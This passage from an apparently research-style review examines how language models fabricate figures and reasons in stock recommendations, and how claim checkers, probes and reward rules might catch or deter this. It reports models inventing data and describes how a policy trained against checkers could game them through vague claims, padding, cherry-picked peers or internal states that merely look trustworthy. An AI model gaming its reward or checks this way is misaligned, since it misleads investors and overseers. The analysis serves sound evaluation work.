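Other assumptions contradicted nothing but had little support. One agent assumed Apple's revenue would grow 4% a year, based on high single-digit growth in services and low growth in hardware, but didn't explain why either would grow at that rate. A professional report projected 7%, mainly because it expected higher unit sales and modest price increases to raise iPhone revenue by 6% a year. The analyst may be wrong, but readers can compare the unit sales forecast with Apple's later sales.

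The clearest example of an unjustified multiple comes from a report that valued a company's shares at \$213 from its expected cash flows. The report then cited "the potential for some multiple expansion" as the company carried out its AI plans, and set a target price of \$210. The published excerpt gives neither the size of the expansion nor the comparable companies that would justify it. An expanding multiple should also raise the target, but the target is below the \$213 valuation. A professional report on what appears to be the same company valued its shares at \$175 if regulators damaged its search business and \$266 if it kept its dominance.

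Gemini's average for assumptions, though, was 2.00, slightly above Firm A's 1.91. The professionals' advantage came from coherence and depth. The examples of good practice don't mean that every analyst justified every number.

### Chatbots picking Spanish shares

Most private investors would ask a chatbot for a recommendation rather than a research report. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested this use for Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. A score near 1 predicted that the share would beat the market over the next month.

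The researchers asked in three ways. A plain question let the chatbot choose its own method. A structured prompt listed six weighted categories, such as valuation and growth, and the measures to use for each. In the guided version, a person reviewed the structured answer and had the chatbot correct its mistakes over several rounds.

The researchers sorted the failures into four classes.

| Class of failure | Examples |
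|---|---|
| Retrieving data | Used a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data; used the accounts of Amadeus Fire for Amadeus IT Group, a different company |
| Interpreting finance | Turned a description of a company as "overvalued" into a multiple of 22 times earnings; treated a low multiple as a bad sign |
| Calculating | Gave a weighted score of 0.71 where the correct result was 0.56; replaced missing earnings with zero |
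| Checking and explaining its own work | Gave every bank the same default score of 0.85; admitted an error in a company's return on equity, then used the wrong figure again |

The chatbot made up both the closing price and the multiple of 22, but the multiple is harder to catch. The cited source does describe the company as expensive, so a reader who checked it might not notice that the figure was missing.

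Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk report no error rates because they consider such rates too dependent on the prompt and the model. Their examples show that these failures happen in ordinary use, but not how often. They saw fewer failures as the chatbots improved over the ten months, though all four classes still occurred in January 2026.

They also warn of a "fluency trap", in which a coherent explanation keeps readers from noticing wrong numbers. Investors without financial training are most at risk because they may trust a recommendation without understanding its limits. This is research by a regulator's staff, not a formal public notice, but it is a fairly direct warning about the kind of answer a conviction rubric would reward.

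### Whether guided picks beat the market

To test whether the scores were useful, the researchers simulated a portfolio that each month bought the five highest-scoring shares and bet against the five lowest.

| How they asked | Average monthly return above the index | Shares classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Guided by a person | 3.04% | 57.1% |

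With guidance, all four chatbots' picks beat the index, although DeepSeek's result was significant only at the 10% level. The result from plain questions was indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers acknowledge that ten monthly observations are very few. Guidance also raised the return without raising the proportion of correct classifications, so the gain came from the ten stocks at the extremes. The person sometimes kept making corrections after the first trading day of the month. These corrections were supposed to use only earlier information, but a reviewer who has seen the market move may find that hard to ignore.

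The researchers also gave the chatbots each company's regulatory filings from the previous month and averaged the resulting score with the earlier one. Directional accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.9%. Monthly excess returns rose from 0.4% to 1.0% for plain questions but fell from 2.2% to 1.7% for structured prompts and from 3.0% to 2.0% for guided ones. DeepSeek largely caused the declines, because it often failed to read long filings to the end. Without DeepSeek, the average monthly excess return across all three methods rose from 1.7% to 2.5%. These results do not show whether the filings reduced the number of invented figures.

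### Report quality and returns

*Herculean* (Peng, Xie et al., 2026) scored reports and returns separately, using more recent models. It combined six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with five agent frameworks, the software that lets a model call tools and work through many steps. Each of the 30 combinations wrote weekly reports on Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia for 13 weeks in early 2026. The agents could look up prices, news and filings, and every report ended with a rating from "strong sell" to "strong buy".

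Grok 4.7 graded each report against a yes-or-no checklist, with access to the supporting evidence. The checklist covered content accuracy, evidence fidelity (whether claims matched the available prices, news and filings) and reasoning. The average of the three scores was the report's quality score out of 10. The return was calculated by treating each rating as a position in the shares. A "strong buy" meant owning the shares in full, a "hold" meant owning none and a "strong sell" meant betting against them.

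Higher-quality reports did not come with better returns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a framework called OpenClaw produced the best reports, with an average quality score of 8.82, but their ratings lost money on average. Across all combinations and companies, each extra point of quality was associated with a return about 0.25 percentage points lower, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.19$). Peng and colleagues ran this analysis on the combined quality score, so it doesn't show how evidence fidelity alone relates to returns.

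The mismatch may be partly because all four shares fell during the test, by 6% to 22%. In the simplest framework, Claude Sonnet 5 had a return of exactly zero on Tesla in all three runs, as a permanent "hold" would, while the shares lost 17%. That caution avoided a loss here, but it would have missed gains in a rising market.

A high quality score doesn't rule out fabrication either. A second judge re-marked 1,391 reports on 58,374 items, which is about 42 items per report, or 14 for each of the three dimensions. Failing one item therefore costs roughly

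$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{10}{14}\approx0.24$$

points. A report that scored 10 without an invented earnings figure would still score about 9.8 with it, if only one item covered the figure, and 10 if none did. The two judges agreed on 93% of the items, but they used the same list, so their agreement says nothing about figures the list left out. Models had written the items, and no person had validated them.

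Another task in the same benchmark suggests that current models seldom misread a figure when they can look it up. Agents had to find a reported value in a company's electronically tagged accounts and then calculate what it should have been. In the simplest framework, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wrong reported value in 2.5% of cases and the other five models never did, although some of them often failed to submit a valid answer. Even the best combination of model and framework completed only 54.7% of cases correctly, mostly because the recalculation went wrong. If the same holds for report writing, agents are more likely to invent earnings when they have no tagged figure to look up.

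### Reasons that the evidence did not contain

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) removed the search step in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models 36 short statements about two unnamed companies and required each model to choose one company's stock to buy. Company A had 8 positive statements and 4 negative ones, and Company B had 16 and 8, so two-thirds of the statements about each company were positive.

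Some of the explanations cited evidence that wasn't in the statements provided. One published explanation cited Company B's "strong P/E ratios, ROIC, and risk-adjusted returns based on the statements provided". One statement mentions risk-adjusted returns, but none gives a price-to-earnings ratio or a return on invested capital. Another explanation credited B's managers with a proven record of successful decisions, although a new team had taken over only the previous March, according to the statements.

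Both explanations fill a gap in the evidence with the sort of thing an analyst would say. Mai and colleagues classified the explanations of three small open models by style of argument, but did not count how many contained an invented reason.

Their main finding is that, on average, the models picked the smaller company 31% of the time and people 40%, where the researchers expected 50% from an unbiased reader. That benchmark is debatable, because a careful reader who had to choose could reasonably prefer the larger company every time. If every proportion of good news is equally likely at the outset, the best estimate of the proportion is 17/26, or 65.4%, after 16 positive statements out of 24, and 9/14, or 64.3%, after 8 out of 12. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models tested, picked the smaller company 43% of the time, the same as when both companies had 12 statements.

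Another of their tasks points to an error that claim-by-claim audits can miss. In one scenario, the owners of three construction companies have relatives staying at the same guesthouse, all three companies later raise their prices, and their shares do well. In the other, a colleague exchanges many emails with the boss shortly before the reader is refused a promotion. The models rated how likely the events were to be connected, on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the two scenarios, GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24 and people averaged 4.34. GPT-5.2 did respond to evidence: its average fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection.

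A stock thesis often depends on the links it draws between facts. A report on Tarnholt could give the right earnings and a real FDA date, then claim without support that approval would persuade investors to pay 25 times earnings. Looking up each fact separately would not catch the unsupported claim.

### Whether training caused the errors

No audit of finished reports can show that rewarding a model for conviction caused their errors. Haque and colleagues and Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk both tested commercial products whose training they couldn't see or change. The agents also differed in their underlying models, search engines and ways of planning, any of which could explain why Grok's citations failed more often than OpenAI's. The training experiments on financial models could compare a model with an earlier version of itself, which auditors of somebody else's product usually can't do.

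The prompts may have caused some of the errors by themselves. The structured prompt in the Spanish study required a table with the raw value, date and source of every measure for one company. It included a promise of a \$1,000 tip for a better solution and a threat of a penalty for a badly built model, but no option to leave a value blank. A model that hadn't been trained to sound confident might still have invented a number to complete the table.

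The JPMorganChase audit gives an idea of how large such effects can be, because it tested the same agents on the same companies and quarters in two report formats. When the agents switched from Firm A's format to Firm B's, the share of supported claims fell from 69.6% to 45.0% for Gemini and from 53.2% to 40.6% for Grok. It fell only 3 percentage points for OpenAI and rose 5 for Perplexity.

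## Checking claims against filings

An audit tests a finished report once, but a developer can check every answer a policy writes against the company's own filings instead of the page the model cited. The checker splits the thesis into claims, identifies exactly what each one refers to, finds the relevant passage, compares the claim with it, and turns the verdicts into a score. A mistake at any step can cause the checker to accept an invented figure or reject a true one.

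### One thesis, claim by claim

Suppose a policy writes this in March 2026:

> Tarnholt is a buy. It earned \$2.40 a share in fiscal 2025, and revenue reached \$160 million in the fourth quarter. The FDA will decide on its migraine drug by 30 June. At 25 times earnings, in line with peers, the shares are worth \$60.

Tarnholt's 10-K reports earnings of \$1.80 a share and revenue of \$600 million for the year. Its latest 10-Q reports revenue of \$160 million for the third quarter and \$455 million for the first nine months.

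| Claim | What the checker has to pin down | What it finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned \$2.40 a share in fiscal 2025 | Whether this means earnings under standard accounting rules or "adjusted" earnings | \$1.80 in the 10-K | Contradicted |
| Revenue of \$160 million in the fourth quarter | The three months to December | \$600 million − \$455 million = \$145 million | Contradicted |
| FDA decision by 30 June | Which application, and where the date comes from | Nothing in the filings | Not found |
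| Peers trade at 25 times earnings | Which peers, which year's earnings, prices on which day | No peers named | Too vague to check |
| Shares worth \$60 | Nothing further | 25 × \$2.40 = \$60 | Correct arithmetic on a false figure |

The revenue claim gives a real figure for the wrong quarter. A checker that only searched for "\$160 million" would find it in the 10-Q and pass the claim. Companies don't file a 10-Q for the fourth quarter, so to check a figure for that quarter, the checker has to subtract the nine-month total from the full-year total. Lee and colleagues show their rubric writer doing this for the restaurant chain Texas Roadhouse. Its capital spending was \$354.3 million in 2024 and \$246.5 million in the first 39 weeks, which leaves \$107.8 million for the last quarter.

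The checker can make mistakes when it splits sentences into claims, before it searches the filing. If it splits the second sentence and keeps only "revenue reached \$160 million", the claim no longer says which quarter the revenue is for. If it keeps "earnings rose from \$1.90 to \$2.40" as one claim, it may find only the \$1.90 in the filing and still accept both numbers.

A claim can be correct about the company and year but misleading about which accounting measure it uses. In the same earnings release, Kraft Heinz reported 2024 net income of \$2,746 million and adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation and several other items, of \$6,363 million. A thesis that said the company "earned \$6.4 billion" would be presenting adjusted EBITDA as net income.

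### Reading a figure from the right table

Models are good at reading figures from a filing once they have the right part of it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, hid 2,406 figures in the management discussion sections of annual reports from 453 large US companies. Models had to restore each figure from the section's tables and the neighbouring sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 got 95.6% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%, while Qwen3-8B managed 30.6%. (Claude's published scores by type of figure add up to only about 92%, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

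These models are from 2025, and newer ones should do better. But the test was somewhat easy, because the researchers kept a figure only if the same three leading models all agreed that the context was enough to work it out. The often-quoted error rate of 10% to 20% on multi-step calculations comes from only ten figures.

A common mistake was getting the scale wrong, such as writing "\$150" for "\$150 million". Correcting that error alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. A checker with the same weakness would reject true claims as well as accept false ones.

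Figures that a reader has to derive are harder. One hidden figure was the \$20.2 million that a property fund paid for 90% of a venture that had bought a shopping centre for \$62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered \$55.9 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the mortgage in a table, subtracted it from the price before taking 90%, and got the right answer.

### How close is close enough

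A checker also needs a rule for when two numbers match. Zhang and colleagues convert both to the same scale and round them to the coarser of the two precisions, so "\$1,230 million" matches "USD 1.23 billion". The rule is sensible for their test, where the model has no incentive to be vague. In training, though, a model could learn to pass the check by giving vague figures. For example, "about \$2 a share" is precise only to the dollar, so it matches both the true \$1.80 and the false \$2.40.

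A percentage tolerance can let a figure from the wrong quarter pass. One expert-written rubric in *FrontierFinance* gave Tesla's automotive sales for the fourth quarter of 2024 as \$18.83 billion. An analyst reviewing it for Lee and colleagues recognized this as the third-quarter figure; the correct one was \$18.659 billion. Lee and colleagues' own rubric has the correct figure but accepts anything within 1% of it, which includes \$18.83 billion. If a company's sales change little from quarter to quarter, a checker with that tolerance has to check the label as well as the number to detect a wrong quarter.

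### Finding the passage

*FAITH* supplied the relevant section. In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested systems that had to search for it. They wrote 7,500 questions on 2,472 filings from 43 companies. A third of the questions concern one passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. Finance experts answered the same questions.

| Question type | Experts, fully correct | GPT-5, right passages supplied: fully correct | GPT-5, right passages supplied: wrong | GPT-5, best search method: fully correct |
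|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 92.4% | 43.0% | 15.4% | 26.2% |
| Comparing companies | 82.7% | 43.6% | 28.6% | 10.8% |
| One company over time | 85.9% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 18.8% |

The low scores in the third column partly reflect strict marking. Many of GPT-5's other answers were factually sound but incomplete, which matters less to a checker than being wrong. The last column isn't exactly comparable because it covers 500 questions of each type, and because GPT-5 could also search the web in the runs with supplied passages. Still, the drop is large, and the researchers attribute most of it to the search, which returned none of the needed passages for 75.4% of the comparison questions.

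Some failures closely resemble errors in a stock thesis. One model recalled the right two percentages, 65% and 70%, but swapped the years. Another credited one company with a different company's improvement in cash and mixed in figures from the following year. Keyword search found the right year more often than search by meaning (94.3% against 74.7%), presumably because a year is an exact string.

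A claim checker has an easier task than these systems because the company and period are already given, so it can open the right 10-K directly. For reported totals, it may not need to search text at all, because US companies also file electronically tagged accounts. The *Fin-RATE* results are most worrying for peer comparisons, which need figures from several companies.

### How many false claims get through

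In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) measured which kinds of false statements a checker misses. They started from PHANTOM, a benchmark that pairs questions about US filings with faithful and false answers. A model wrote new false answers in nine categories, and a separate pass confirmed 3,654 of them as false. The researchers then tested whether a language-model detector could catch them. The table shows six of the categories, with invented examples about stocks.

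| Type of error | Missed | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 5.3% | "The FDA requires Tarnholt to run a further trial" |
| Numerical | 6.8% | Earnings of \$2.40 instead of \$1.80 |
| Temporal | 11.1% | Third-quarter revenue given as fourth-quarter |
| Entity | 17.6% | A competitor's revenue given as Tarnholt's |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% | "Higher sales will persuade investors to pay 25 times earnings" |
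| Reasoning error | 38.2% | Falling margins given as proof of pricing power |

The detector caught about 93% of wrong numbers but only about 74% of unsupported inferences. An average over all error types would hide this difference, which matters because a stock thesis depends on both numbers and inferences. The detector also missed more of the false answers that differed most from the correct one. It caught a swapped number in an otherwise accurate sentence more easily than a fluent passage that was wrong throughout.

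The detector was right on 80.2% of all the answers. About 89% of the answers were false, so a detector that rejected everything would have scored higher, but it would have been useless because it would have rejected every true answer too. Based on a calculation from the published rates, the detector seems to have rejected only about a dozen of the 431 faithful answers, or 3%. Most of the faithful answers were failed attempts at writing a false one, so the 3% rate may not apply to true claims in an analyst's report.

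Chen and colleagues then improved the prompt so that the detector first decides whether an answer is false, then identifies the kind of error. Accuracy rose to 95.6%, but this version also receives the correct answer. A developer who already had the correct answer for every claim in a thesis would have little need for a detector, so the first results are a better guide to checking stock recommendations.

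### Signals from inside the model

Another approach, which needs no search, is to look for signs that the model is unsure. Obvious signs, such as disagreement among repeated answers, can be absent when a model is confidently wrong. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had three small open models answer questions on filing excerpts, then sampled eight more answers to each question. On FinQA, the larger of two question sets, when all eight samples agreed, 15% to 23% of the answers were still wrong.

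Wang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. If $\bar h$ is the average activation over the answer's tokens, taken two-thirds of the way through the network, the probe's score is

$$m=\sigma(w^\top\bar h+b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A low score marks an answer as suspicious.

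Among the confident FinQA answers, the probe ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one 70% to 77% of the time. The best signal from the model's output, such as its own true-or-false verdict on the answer, did so 55% to 62% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, but in a pilot, a probe on an untrained network reached about 63% from surface features of the text alone, so the real gain from probing the trained model is smaller than the margin over guessing.

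The practical use is to decide which answers a person should review. The table assumes that reviewers can read one answer in five.

| Model | Answers that were wrong | Errors caught using the model's own verdict | Errors caught using the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 37% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 32% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 36% | 38% |

For Qwen, this means that 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and reviewers catch 13 or 14 of them by reading the 20 answers the probe flags. About one in five of the 80 unread answers is still wrong. The probe is a good way to choose which answers to review when time is limited, but the answers it doesn't flag haven't been checked.

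The probe takes almost no compute to run, but it requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models for outside users. Wang tested nothing larger than 9 billion parameters. A probe trained on one question set also did badly on the other, often worse than the output signals. The models were given the right excerpt, so their errors were misreadings and miscalculations. Inventing a figure without a filing to read may produce different activations.

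An earlier detector compares how likely the model finds its answer with and without the evidence. Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, calls the difference the capacity lift:

$$\Delta L=\log p(A\mid Q,E)-\log p(A\mid Q),$$

where $A$ is the answer, $Q$ the question and $E$ the evidence. If the 10-K makes "\$2.40" no more likely, the model probably didn't get the number from the 10-K. Combined with other features, including how much repeated answers vary, this ranked false answers above true ones 89% of the time with GPT-3.5-turbo.

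The evidence is thin, though. The test had 200 samples, and the researcher made half of them false by altering a number, swapping a name, reversing a direction or adding a fact. A model may rate its own inventions as more natural than such edits. The "92%" reduction in the paper's title applies only when the system accepts the 30% of answers it scores as most reliable. At that level, about 2 of 60 accepted answers were false (3.3%), compared with about 26 of 60 (43.3%) under a simpler method. When the system accepted 90% of answers, 44.4% of those were false.

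### When the catalyst isn't in a filing

A catalyst can be real even if no filing mentions it. Tarnholt might have announced the FDA's date only in a press release, or a reporter might have learned of it from the agency. An analyst can also estimate the date if the company announced when it applied, based on how long such reviews usually take. This is legitimate if the thesis labels the date as an estimate, but not if it presents the date as fact, as in "The FDA will decide by 30 June."

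How much a failed search proves depends on how good the search is. Let $r$ be the share of catalysts in a policy's answers that are real, and $s$ the chance that the checker finds evidence of a real one. If it finds nothing, the probability that the catalyst is real anyway is

$$\frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s)+1-r}.$$

If 70% of cited catalysts are real ($r=0.7$) and a search finds 90% of real events, a catalyst the search doesn't find has a 19% chance of being real, so it is probably invented. If the search finds only 45% of real events, that chance rises to 56%. The lower search rate is plausible, since the best search method in *Fin-RATE* put a relevant passage in its top ten results for only 45% of single-passage questions. A catalyst checker therefore needs to search news and company announcements as well as filings, and to report "not found" separately from "false".

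### When every fact about the multiple is true

Suppose the policy improves its thesis and names two peers, which trade at 24 and 26 times earnings. The checker looks up their prices and earnings and confirms both multiples. But three other comparable drug makers trade at 12, 15 and 17 times earnings. The median of all five is 17, and 17 times the true earnings of \$1.80 is about \$31, well below today's price of \$45. The policy passed the check because its statements were all true, even though it chose the peers that suit its conclusion.

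A checker can confirm that the peers' multiples use earnings from the same year and prices from the same day. Choosing the right peers takes judgment, and one safeguard is to settle the list before the policy answers. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee and colleagues do something similar for questions that involve a group. Before any research begins, they have a model write down who belongs to the group and when the list is complete. An analyst could still argue for a narrower group, but would have to give the reason.

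For judgments, their scoring gives 6/13 of the points to the conclusion and the rest to the evidence and reasoning behind it. All six models they tested scored highest on judgment criteria. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 86.5% on judgment criteria and 68.6% on factual criteria. The two sets of criteria cover different questions, but judgment criteria also accept any well-supported conclusion, so a policy in training would probably earn those points more easily.

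### Whether the judge opens the source

The criteria in *FinAutoRubric* are a good model of what to ask for in a grounded recommendation. The experts' guidance requires an answer to distinguish what a company disclosed from what the writer estimated, assumed or could not find. In the system's bank of 200 reusable tasks, 196 have at least one criterion based on this rule. The entry for a credit report, a close relative of a stock recommendation, requires these things among others:

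- identifiable sources for the main figures, with estimates labelled as estimates;
- a date for prices, ratings and other figures that move with the market;
- a valuation against named comparisons, with its method and assumptions;
- developments that would weaken the conclusion.

A model can easily satisfy a criterion that asks for a source by inventing one, as happens with closed-book judges. *FinAutoRubric* guards against this mostly by checking the expected figures before any answer is written. One model finds each figure and records its source, and a second model, from a different company, reopens the source and redoes the calculation. The judge then compares the answer with the checked figure.

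Lee and colleagues don't describe the judges opening any sources. The judges see the agent's search record, with each result cut to 2,000 characters, so they might notice that an agent never opened the 10-K it cites. A later review step also removes rubric requirements for sources when the question didn't ask for them. In the final Texas Roadhouse rubric, for example, the expected answer is 11.8% and a citation is explicitly not required.

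That is reasonable for a figure on the list, because a number can be correct without a footnote. But the list covers only what the rubric writer looked up, and even those figures can be wrong. Lee and colleagues report that three of the 45 expert-written rubrics analysts reviewed contained errors, one of which was the Tesla figure.

### Rewarding each claim

The most direct use of a check in training is to score every claim. Let a supported claim earn $v$ points, a rejected claim lose $L$, and an omitted claim earn nothing. If the checker rejects an invented claim with probability $p$, inventing loses points on average when

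$$L>v\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At the detection rates from the PHANTOM analysis, the penalty only has to exceed 0.07$v$ for wrong numbers and 0.36$v$ for unsupported inferences. A closed-book judge catches so little that it would need far heavier penalties, as the break-even rates for the Tarnholt rubric showed. Penalizing each claim separately also means that a second fabrication adds as much to the penalty as the first.

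Those detection rates assume the checker has the right passage. Suppose it finds the passage for only 45% of claims, and among those it catches 93% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 3% of the true ones. Its overall accuracy then depends heavily on how it treats the other 55%.

| A claim the checker can't find | True claims that earn points | True claims that lose points | Penalty needed to deter invention |
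|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as supported | 99% | 1% | 1.4$v$ |
| Counts as rejected | 44% | 56% | 0.03$v$ |
| Earns and loses nothing | 44% | 1% | 0.08$v$ |

The last option looks best. It deters invention with a light penalty and rarely penalizes true claims. However, the policy gets no credit for true facts that are hard to find, so it may stop mentioning them. An invented catalyst, which no search will find, earns the same reward as leaving the catalyst out.

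None of these sources used its own check to train a model, and Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude such training from their study. The closest test is the evidence check in *Trade-R1*, which compared a model's reasons with the day's news and almost eliminated measured hallucinations on Chinese shares.

The amount of checking required is a serious obstacle. A training loop like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used samples 16 answers per question. If each answer has 23 claims, about the average for OpenAI's agent in the JPMorganChase audit, the loop needs 368 checks every time a question comes up. Looking up reference figures in advance moves this work to the start. *FinAutoRubric* allows its writer and reviewers up to 110 minutes per question, but a developer can use the resulting rubric for every answer to that question until a new filing makes it out of date.

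### Zeroing the score

A gate applies the zero rule described earlier whenever the checker rejects a claim. This deters fabrication more strongly than a penalty for each rejected claim, but it also penalizes honest answers much more. If the checker wrongly rejects each true claim with probability $f$, independently of the others, an honest thesis with $n$ claims passes with probability $(1-f)^n$. At $f=3\%$, a thesis with 5 claims passes 86% of the time, and one with 23 claims passes about half the time.

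A safe alternative for the policy is the "tentative buy" described earlier, which gives a rating and a risk but no figures. It earns 6 of the 14 points on the Tarnholt rubric and has almost nothing for the gate to reject. On average, it scores higher than a fully grounded thesis with at least 28 claims when $f=3\%$, or at least nine claims when $f=10\%$.

A gate is therefore best limited to claims that the checker rarely gets wrong, such as a reported total that contradicts the company's tagged accounts. It is poorly suited to claims like "in line with peers."

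### Reviewing before publication

A finished report needs only one round of checks, so the review can search more widely and have a person look at doubtful cases. The reviewer can delete a bad sentence and keep the rest of the report. Wrongly rejecting a claim at this stage wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, whereas during training it would have taught the model to avoid a true statement.

A weakness of review is that the policy learns nothing from it. If training on a conviction rubric has made fabrication common, reviewers will face more false claims than they can read, and a probe like Wang's would still leave more than half the errors in place at a 20% budget. Review can also become an unintended reward. If the developer later trains on the reports that passed, the policy will learn whatever gets past the reviewers. Training against the probe would likewise reward internal states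 that look trustworthy, and Wang did not test whether the probe would still work afterwards.

### Learning to say less that anyone can check

Rewarding a model for passing checks gives it an incentive to make fewer checkable claims. Suppose the developer scores the share of claims that the checker supports. A thesis with nine supported claims and one rejected claim scores 0.9, while a thesis that claims only that Tarnholt makes medicines scores 1.0. If the developer scores the number of supported claims instead, the model can pad its answer with trivial facts such as the company's address and number of employees.

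Vagueness is probably the more likely response when the rubric also rewards conviction. "Earnings power is inflecting" sounds decisive, and no line in a 10-K contradicts it. Li and Liu's detector also performed worst on unsupported trends. A policy trained against a checker that matches numbers could well shift toward such claims, although none of these studies measured this.

The developer can limit this by deciding in advance what the answer must contain and how precisely. A criterion such as "States diluted earnings per share for fiscal 2025, to the cent" gives no points to an answer that omits the figure or says only "about \$2" or "strong earnings". This works for earnings because every company reports them. Not every company has a dated catalyst, so a rubric for catalysts would need to give credit for "I found no dated catalyst", as described earlier.
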